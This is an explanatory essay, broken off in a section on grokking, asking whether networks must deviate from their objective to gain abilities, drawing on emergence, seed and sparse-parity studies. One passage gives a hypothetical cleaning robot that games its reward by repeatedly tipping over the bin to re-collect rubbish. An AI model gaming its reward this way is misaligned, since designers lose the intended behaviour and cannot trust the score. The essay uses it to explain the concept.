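# Do neural networks have to deviate from their training objective to gain new abilities or preferences?

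## What would it mean for a network to deviate from its training objective?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to raise or lower a measured quantity, such as the reward that a game-playing program collects or the error in predicting the next word of a text. That quantity is the training objective. Trained networks often have abilities that nobody set out to give them, and some come to favour outcomes that nobody chose. A common explanation is that the network must first have deviated from its objective.

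The strongest version of this claim is that a network must deviate from its training objective to gain a new ability or preference. On this view, training can only strengthen what a network already does, so anything new must first appear as a deviation, such as an odd output or a random change, before training can keep it.

### Why the claim is attractive

The best-known analogy is evolution. Natural selection preserves useful variants but does not create them, so mutation has to produce them first. Trial-and-error learning works similarly. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes. They clawed at everything in reach until they happened to open the door, and over many trials they stopped making the useless movements.

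In 1960 another psychologist, Donald Campbell, extended the pattern to human thought under the name "blind variation and selective retention". As *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* sets out the theory, creative thinking has three necessary conditions: something that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve and reproduce what selection picks. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, goes further and derives the theory from the meaning of the word "creative". Simonton scores the creativity of an idea as

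c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. An idea that was certain to occur, or that the thinker already knew to be useful, scores zero however good it is. On this definition nobody can be creative by going straight to what they know will work.

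Some AI researchers have reached a similar practical conclusion. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes novelty search, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's method for evolving programs. It scores programs on how much their behaviour differs from earlier behaviour and gives no score for reaching the goal. The reasoning is that nobody knows the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal, so scoring programs on how close they are to it can lead the search into a dead end. The paper adds that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

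These arguments are too weak to establish the claim. Blind variation is not the same as random variation. Simonton once equated the two, but now calls that change to Campbell's theory unwarranted. A variation is blind when the chance of producing it has no connection with its usefulness, so a burglar who tries every combination of a lock in order is searching blindly but not randomly. *The Predictive Creative Mind* also reports the objection that completely blind variation would be too inefficient for the large, ill-defined problems that people solve by having ideas. Campbell's own law, quoted in *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*, is that more trials, and more varied ones, give a better chance of a useful innovation. That is a reason to expect variation to help, but it doesn't show that nothing new can appear without it.

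Simonton's derivation has a different gap. The definition implies that a creative idea was improbable at the start, but an improbable response can become probable in several ways, such as when a teacher shows a pupil the answer. Much of neural network training resembles that case more than mutation.

### How training works

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, describe an imaginary network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron holds a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer through connections that each multiply it by a weight. If a neuron that responds to paws has an activation of 0.17, and its connection to "dog" has a weight of 18, it adds 0.17 × 18 = 3.06 to the score for "dog". The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Donner and colleagues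 call this example a caricature, because nobody tells a real network to look for paws. It finds patterns in the data, and people later recognise some of those patterns as features.

To train the network, engineers first choose a loss, a formula that gives a larger number for a worse answer. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives two standard ones: a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and, where the answer is a number, the squared distance from the correct value. The loss on one example is of little interest by itself. What matters is an average, and there are two averages to keep apart:

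- The empirical objective is the average loss on the m examples in the training set: Fₘ(g) = (1/m) Σ f(g, zᵢ, yᵢ), where g is the network, f the loss, zᵢ an input and yᵢ its correct answer.
- The population objective is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from: F(g) = E[f(g, Z, Y)].

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review of the field, treats the population objective as the ideal target. Engineers can rarely compute it, since they have only a sample of the data, so they use the empirical objective instead. Weissmann shows that a network at the exact minimum of the empirical objective falls short of the best possible network on the population objective by at most twice the largest gap between the two objectives for any network. This gap is small when there is plenty of representative data, but with little data a network can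 do perfectly on the empirical objective and badly on the population objective.

Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and its answer is always w. If the correct answers for its two training examples are 2 and 4, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct answer, then the average loss is (w − 3)² + 1, which is lowest at w = 3. If w starts at 0, the slope is −6, and a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. The steps keep getting smaller as w approaches 3.

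In this procedure, the correct answers are in the data, and the slope gives the direction of improvement before the weight moves. The procedure does not try out variants and keep the good ones. Thorndike's cats are a much closer comparison for reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives a reward that measures how good its action was but doesn't indicate which action would have been best.

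### Five things that "deviation" can mean

People who say that novelty needs deviation may have any of the following in mind.

1. Varied outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program that always takes the likeliest word produces the same text each time. One that draws words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, sometimes picks an unlikely one.

2. Noisy updates. An exact slope requires a pass through all the data, so engineers usually estimate it from a few examples picked at random, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. In the one-weight network, an update from the first example alone moves w from 0 to 0.4, and an update from the second moves it to 0.8. The exact step goes to 0.6, which is the average of the two. Weissmann writes every such update as the exact step plus a noise term that averages to zero, whatever has happened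 earlier in training.

3. Added terms. Engineers often train on the loss plus something else. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, has the effect here of a penalty on large w. With a penalty of 0.5w² the lowest point moves from w = 3 to w = 2. A similar addition in reinforcement learning is the exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

4. A missed optimum. The trained network does not minimise its objective. If training of the one-weight network stops after two steps, w stays at 1.08. A larger network may also settle in a local minimum, a point that is at least as low as everything close by although somewhere further off the loss is lower still.

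5. Unintended behaviour. The network does something that its designers did not want, or something that the objective left open. Imagine that in the training photographs of the animal network every dog stands on grass and no bear or human does. A function that detects dogs and a function that detects grass then have the same loss, and the objective does not settle which of them the network will compute.

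### How they come apart

A process can deviate in one of these ways without deviating in the others. The clearest case is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the written reward in a way that its designers did not intend. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and it learns to keep tipping the bin over and collecting the rubbish again. The robot is following its written objective exactly, and it scores higher than a robot that cleans the room and stops. If the engineers had ended training before the robot found this trick, it would have cleaned the room as they hoped but missed its optimum. Bringing an agent closer to its optimum can therefore move its behaviour further from what its designers intended.

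The training objective also counts the rare actions that an agent samples, weighted by their probability, so taking one is not a deviation from the objective. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines an agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, where the expectation is over the actions that the agent's own policy produces. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses its next action. For example, if a policy picks action A nine times in ten, for a reward of 1, and action B one time in ten, for a reward of 5, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and B contributes 0.5 of that total.

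Something similar holds for a language model that only predicts text. If "mat" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time in the data and "sofa" follows it 40% of the time, the model minimizes its prediction error by giving the words exactly those probabilities. A model that meets its objective perfectly will therefore produce "sofa" in about four out of ten samples. A program that always prints the most likely word would never produce "sofa", so its output would match the data less well.

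Noisy updates are harder to classify because each one departs from the exact slope, though they follow it on average. Whether an update deviates also depends on which objective the slope is computed from. Weissmann distinguishes training that draws a fresh example for every update from training that reuses one fixed set. With fresh examples, the noisy slope is on average the slope of the population objective. The exact slope on a small fixed set has no noise but may still point the wrong way for the population objective.

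Whether added terms count as a departure depends on whether the training objective is defined to include them. Weissmann's typical training objective includes the regularisation term. The one-weight network that ends at w = 2 exactly minimises that combined objective, but not the loss alone. Here, "added terms" always refers to a departure from the loss or reward for the task itself.

Defining deviation as unintended behaviour can make the original claim true by definition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify only a network's simple structure and its training algorithm, so every ability it gains is in one sense undesigned. If an ability counts as a deviation just because nobody specified it, then new abilities always require deviation, but we learn nothing about how they arise. The claim is informative only if the deviation is something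 other than the new ability it is supposed to explain, such as a noisy update or a missed optimum.

### What would count as evidence

An emergent ability is one that is absent or at chance level over a range of model sizes or training steps and then appears sharply. Most researchers use the wording of Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) discuss this alongside stricter definitions, one of which also requires a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that accounts for the behaviour. Neither definition mentions a departure from the training objective. According to CSET, the popular idea that models teach themselves skills was never part of any scientific definition. A preference is a stable tendency to choose some outcomes over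 others, and the term doesn't imply feelings. It differs from a reward, which is a number used in training, and an agent can earn reward for one thing but come to choose another.

The claim conflates prerequisites, causes and precursors. A prerequisite is something the result cannot occur without, as an ordinary fire cannot occur without oxygen. A cause brings the result about. A dropped match may cause a fire without being a prerequisite, since a faulty wire could also start one. A precursor only comes before the result, as a falling barometer comes before a storm. Noise in the updates could cause an ability in one training run without being a prerequisite for it.

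Three tests help tell these apart. One is to remove the deviation and see whether the result still appears, for example by training on exact slopes instead of noisy ones. If the result still appears, the noise was not necessary in that set-up. If it does not, the noise may still have been unnecessary, because removing it may have changed something else, such as the number of updates, or only delayed the result beyond the end of the run.

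Another test is to look for a case where the same result occurs without the deviation. A single clean case would refute the claim that the deviation is a prerequisite. Failing to find one would not prove the claim, particularly if almost every engineer trains with noise and few have tried anything else.

The last test is whether the deviation appeared before the ability. A deviation that appears only after the ability has formed can't have caused it or been necessary for it. The removal test is still needed to find out whether an earlier deviation was more than a precursor.

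## Do new abilities appear in language models trained only to predict text?

Most large language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word of existing text. Pretraining is a useful test case because the model's own outputs play no part in it, which rules out one of the five kinds of deviation.

### Why sampled outputs don't matter here

Pretraining starts with a large collection of text, which a program divides into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, the model takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Waterloo NLP's lecture slides, a model given "The cat sat on the" might assign "mat" a probability of 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the actual next token.

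The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The full formula, cross-entropy, has a term for every token in the vocabulary, but the correct probability is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others, so all the other terms drop out (lecture notes from Vassar College, 2025). If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 when the text continues with "mat" and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61 when it continues with "dog". Gradient descent then changes the weights so that the actual token becomes more probable.

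Suppose the text continues with "bench". The model gave "mat" a higher probability, but its next input is still "The cat sat on the bench". Researchers call this method teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) defines it as prediction from the true preceding text instead of the model's own earlier predictions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that the next input goes back to the true token however wrong the prediction is.

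The training program therefore only looks up the model's probability for a token that somebody else wrote, and never has to draw a word from the model's probabilities. Because the model produces no text during pretraining that could affect its later training, any ability that appears at this stage can't have been caused by an odd output.

Teacher forcing trains a model to continue correct text, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* argues that a model trained only on correct text never learns to recover from failure. Recovering from its own errors may therefore be one ability that a model learns poorly through teacher forcing.

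The exception is training on text that language models generated. In distillation, engineers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, so an odd but useful sentence from the teacher could help the student gain an ability. But in off-policy distillation, which *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) analyses, the student still trains only on the teacher's text, not its own. The paper proves that small errors at each step can add up when the student later writes by itself. In the worst case, the gap between student and teacher grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the gap.

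Web text also includes some writing by language models, possibly including earlier versions of the model being trained. A model's own samples can shape its abilities if engineers add them to the training data or reward the good ones, but then the model is no longer trained only to predict other people's text.

### The debate over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. One test used three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The input contained two solved problems followed by a new one, and the models received no further training. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, where the score rose sharply. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. For three-digit addition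 alone, Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% at 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues also describe Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers reasonably suggested that the cause might be the network's structure or its objective of predicting text from left to right, and they proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and the same kind of objective, once it had 540 billion weights.

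A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, which is a simplification, the accuracy is p to the power L. For a five-digit answer this gives:

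| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first column can rise steadily with model size while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit.

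The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks need a long chain of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

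Other researchers doubt that the scoring explains every jump. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct options in two multiple-choice exams, and still found a jump when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. However, Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang studied thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

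*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are. Forecasting has improved for some tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, their estimates held for later models with an error below 2%, but the best attainable scores in mathematics kept rising.

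This dispute is about whether abilities improve suddenly or gradually as models get larger, and the answer makes little difference to whether networks have to deviate from their training objective to gain them. In either case, a larger model that can add where a smaller one couldn't has gained the ability by training to predict text.

### The same training with different seeds

Most plots in this debate show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small networks at each size, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

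Zhao and colleagues used two tasks. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. The training sequences had lengths up to 30, and the test sequences had length 60. In the addition task, the training problems had lengths up to 35, and the test problems had length 40. The networks wrote the sums in reverse order, with markers for matching up the digits, because earlier work had shown that this helps with longer numbers. At each network size, they trained 250 networks for counting and 200 for addition, each from a different random seed. A network can only do well on the long problems if it has learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths in its training data.

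At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that solved many of the long problems and one that solved few. The most common result jumped at a certain size, as in the plots by Wei and colleagues. But for addition, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually as the networks became wider or deeper. A researcher who trained only one network per size could therefore get a sharp jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seed.

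The exception was a sudden improvement between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the addition task. The counting task also required more than one layer. One-layer networks of every width were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but always failed on the longer sequences. Above such a minimum, whether a given run succeeds depends partly on chance. The probability of success usually rises with size, though it can fall for a while. As the counting networks became wider, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose, so average accuracy did too. Accuracy among the successful runs kept improving.

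To check whether their all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly as a network improves. The addition runs still formed two clusters. This is hard to explain as a scoring effect, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can't account for all the sudden differences between models.

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing large models, because training one from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much. They gave random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using 80 different resets for each mixture.

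With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the smaller models (0.5 billion weights) scored near 0%. With 10%, some runs stayed near 0% and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or above. The larger model (1.5 billion weights) consistently scored this high with only 10%. The smaller models' split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results had a single peak (p < 0.001).

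The Qwen experiment shows that luck can decide whether a larger model picks up a skill, but it is weak evidence about abilities that nobody trained for, because the training mixture included MMLU questions. Most of the difference between the clusters is whether the model learned the answer format. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a model that scores near 0% is failing to give valid answers.

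A third experiment is closer to the dog and grass example from the first section. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same correct question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In one set of 80 six-layer networks, most got every test sentence of this second kind right, but some got every one wrong.

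Seeds have less effect on average scores, though models with similar averages can still differ in what they can do. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of the five smallest models in Pythia, an open family of language models. With the originals, this gave ten seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs where the loss had suddenly spiked. But the models often gave different answers to individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two models of the same size was typically about 0.5.

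### Attention and induction heads

The way these models use earlier words helps explain why luck matters so much. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of network built around attention. For each token, a component called an attention head gives a score to that token and every earlier one. The scores add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to their scores. The table of scores is called the head's attention pattern. For example, a head may give the previous token a score near 1, or give all the tokens so far equal scores.

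Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that can copy. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The next word is probably "sat", because that is what followed "cat" the first time. The two heads find it as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before it.
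2. A head in a later layer starts from the second "cat" and searches for a token that carries this information. It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The second head is called an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including in random sequences the model has never encountered, so it is a general procedure rather than a list of memorised phrases. Nobody designs it into the network. Text often repeats itself, so copying lowers a model's prediction error, and gradient descent favours weights that make copying possible.

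Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers disabled these heads in small models, much of that ability disappeared. The evidence for large models is mostly that the two changes happen together, so the heads may account for less of the ability there.

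### Copying an attention pattern into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when such abilities appear. They used the same fifty Pythia runs, which include checkpoints (saved copies of each model) from every 1,000 training steps. One prompt contained a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number. They counted the ability as present when the model's most probable next token was the missing number.

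At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models of each size solved the prompt. At smaller sizes, some seeds succeeded and others never did. Larger models also learned to solve it earlier on average, but the time varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the change was abrupt. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes a model with 410 million weights whose probability for the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain that jump.

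Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it to find what had changed. They gave both models the same prompt and replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the same head's pattern from the later model, changing nothing else. After trying every head separately, they replaced together the patterns of the sixteen heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer. This gave the earlier model most of the later model's performance. Two of the heads had learned the attention patterns needed for copying. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

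They got similar results with three more prompts. One required the model to repeat a word from earlier in the text, another to continue a numbered list, and the third to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of gaining these abilities is learning which tokens to attend to.

The test has limits. In a copying task, a good attention pattern already points to the answer, so transferring the pattern gives the earlier model much of the solution. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The result shows that the earlier model could use the right pattern when given it, but not that it had a general ability to copy. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times. Baherwani and colleagues add that their models all had fewer than a billion weights and that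 the abilities were elementary.

They found more direct evidence in an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern. A small network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones, and the network had to learn which three. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as attention heads began attending to the right bits. When the researchers pushed the attention scores towards those bits, the network learned almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

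### What the seed changes

These runs use the same training objective with different seeds, and successful runs do not seem to depart from that objective more than unsuccessful ones. In the Qwen experiment, the distribution of training losses across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak, even though the MMLU results split into clusters. Pythia models of the same size also reached similar training losses but had different abilities. The loss is averaged over so much text that a model can lack a particular skill and still predict about as well as the others.

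Random initial weights could supply the variation that some people believe novelty needs. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why adding heads helped in their artificial tasks. The eight-bit version was much harder to learn than the three-bit version; there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose three. A network with more heads has more starting points, one of which may be close to a useful pattern.

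But this variation is in where training starts. The model doesn't have to produce odd outputs or do anything other than reduce its prediction error. Supplying the correct pattern also removed most of the delay in the artificial tasks, so a lucky start isn't the only way to find the pattern.

The seed also sets the order of the data, which affects the noise in the updates. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which initial weights and data order contributed equally to variation between runs. All these experiments computed their updates from small batches of examples, so they don't show whether the same abilities would form without noise. Zhao and colleagues did set one added term, weight decay, to zero in the addition task, and many networks still learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data.

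## What happens inside a network before an ability appears?

Many of the networks described above showed little improvement for most of training and then gained an ability quickly. There are two competing explanations for the flat period. Training may be a random search, in which the weights change without useful guidance until they happen to reach a solution. Or the network may improve steadily in ways that don't show up in its accuracy. The idea that networks must deviate from their training objective to gain new abilities fits the random search better, because the network would then find the solution through noise in the updates.

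### A puzzle with no partial credit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) is the founding study of this question. It used a task called sparse parity, which resembles the artificial bit task in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* by Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) describes sparse parity as a light bulb with n switches, only k of which affect the light. Flipping any one of these k switches always turns the light on or off. The learner receives random settings of all the switches, along with whether the light is on for each setting, and has to find the k switches that matter.

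Suppose there are five switches, A to E, and a light is on when A and C are in the same position. A learner who guesses that A and B matter is right whenever B and C are in the same position, which is half the time. A learner who guesses D and E is also right half the time. So a guess with one correct switch is no more accurate than a guess with none, and accuracy improves only when the whole set is right. If three out of 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

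Ordinary training solves small versions of this task, even though no task seems more likely to force a network to search blindly. Barak and colleagues tested 15 network designs on puzzles with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which two, three or four mattered, and used fresh examples at every step. With a suitable step size, every design solved every puzzle within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In almost all the designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly.

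### The evidence against random search

Training time grew as n^O(k), or roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If the weights were wandering at random, training time should instead grow exponentially with n, even when few switches matter. For comparison, 30³ is 27,000, while 2³⁰ is over a billion.

This result is also consistent with some kinds of random search, because a program that tried sets of k switches at random would also need about n^k attempts. The distribution of finishing times is better evidence against random search. A random search has the same chance of success on every attempt, so some searches finish almost at once, and about 7% take less than a tenth of the median time. In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start.

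They also trained networks repeatedly from the same initial weights with different random examples. The loss curves were very similar, whereas different initial weights led to very different training times. If the networks found the solution through noise in their updates, the choice of examples should have mattered more. This may not hold for every task, since data order mattered as much as initial weights in the comparison that Zhao and colleagues cite.

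Barak and colleagues trained networks up to three million neurons wide and found that, beyond a certain width, adding neurons no longer shortened training. This is further evidence that the neurons don't each search separately for the answer. If they did, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should find it much sooner. Extra neurons helped mainly by making exceptionally slow runs less common.

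### How the gradient finds the right switches

A partly correct guess at the set of switches gets no credit, but the slope of the loss contains information about individual switches. In the five-switch puzzle, with +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", a neuron could add up its five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training rewards outputs that agree with the light. The exact slope has a size of 3/16 for the weights of A and C, and 1/16 in the opposite direction for the weights of B, D and E. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises the weights of A and C to 1.019 and lowers the others to 0.994.

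The difference arises because the neuron is active only when most switches are up. For A, the slope measures how closely the neuron's activity is related to the position of C alone. For B, it measures how closely that activity is related to a combination of A, B and C, and this relation is weaker. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as puzzles get larger, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows about as n^(k−1), where n is the total number of switches and k is the number of important ones. With four important switches, doubling the total therefore requires about eight times as many examples.

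In a large puzzle, the slope from a small batch is mostly noise, but the useful part keeps pointing the same way while the noise changes direction from one update to the next. Suppose the useful part moves a weight by 1 unit per step and the noise moves it by about 20. After 100 steps, the useful part has moved the weight 100 units and the noise about 200. After 10,000 steps, the useful part has moved it 10,000 units and the noise about 2,000. On this account, training has to average out the noise, and the network would find the switches sooner without it.

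Accuracy can stay flat while this happens. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that divides the switches into groups, with one important switch in each. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. With three groups, exact gradient descent makes each important weight grow at a rate equal to the product of the other two important weights, and leaves the unimportant weights unchanged. If all the weights start at 1, each important weight at time t is 1/(1 − t).

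Now suppose that each group has 101 switches. In a typical example, the 100 unimportant ones add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, so the important switch has little influence until its weight approaches 10:

| Time | Weight of each important switch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.975 | 40 | over 99% |

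The weights grow from the start, but most of the improvement in accuracy comes in the last tenth of training. This calculation has no noise, so a sudden jump in accuracy doesn't show that the network found the answer by chance. Barak and colleagues prove that on large puzzles, such a network has an error above 49% for nearly all of its training.

In more ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss was flat, and they could distinguish this rise from random drift. Their proof for standard two-layer networks is more limited than their experiments, because it assumes particular initial weights and very large batches. In the experiments, many designs learned even from one example at a time. The n^O(k) pattern held only for small puzzles; with more switches, training times grew faster.

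Luck matters more when data is scarce. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on fixed sets of examples, with 50 runs for each combination of dataset size and network width. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples because they are more likely to contain neurons whose starting weights happen to make the important switches easier to detect. Here width does act like a parallel search. But the neurons already differ when training begins, as the attention heads do in Baherwani and colleagues' models, and gradient descent still has to strengthen the lucky ones.

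### Do unusual outputs come first?

Sparse parity has only two possible answers, which limits how strange a network's outputs can be. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied a task with longer answers. A small transformer received 16 numbers and had to write the first one, then add each neighbouring pair and write the remainder after dividing the sum by 17. For 3, 5 and 14, the answer would be 3, 8 and 2.

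The network soon learned to copy the first number, but the rest of its output became repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the numbers it wrote were the same as the next one. The loss then barely fell until about step 150, when it dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network's attention gradually shifted toward the right inputs, and the repetition declined.

This is the clearest case of unusual behaviour before an ability appears. To test whether the ability depended on it, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention scores. When they multiplied the scores for the correct inputs by ten from the start, the network learned faster and repeated itself less. When they reduced those scores, the plateau lasted longer and the repetition continued. Networks that started with the attention settings of a fully trained network learned the task without a significant plateau or much repetition.

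Repetition therefore looks like a symptom of the missing attention pattern. Networks with the right pattern learned the task without repetition, so it was not a prerequisite. Repetition is also the opposite of the variety that evolution-style explanations require, and the network never trained on its own outputs.

Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour in the earliest checkpoints of Pythia, which answered many prompts by repeating a single token, such as a line break. The internal states for different tokens were also nearly identical in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, another open language model.

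Some visible signs of a coming ability are early improvements at the task itself. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six sizes of transformer on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and multiplication. The probability of the correct answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' point that all-or-nothing scores hide gradual progress. These early outputs don't depart from the training objective.

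### Oscillations and spikes in the loss

The loss curve may also show signs of an ability before it appears. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for early signs of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They trained a small transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. In one run, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training examples within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to do so on new ones.

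Notsawo and colleagues then varied the step size and the weight decay and measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. Most settings with strong early oscillations led to generalisation within 10,000 steps, but large step sizes could increase the oscillations without producing grokking. Every update used the whole training set, so random batches can't explain the oscillations. Notsawo and colleagues suggest that the network was bouncing between the steep sides of a narrow valley in the loss while moving slowly along the bottom.

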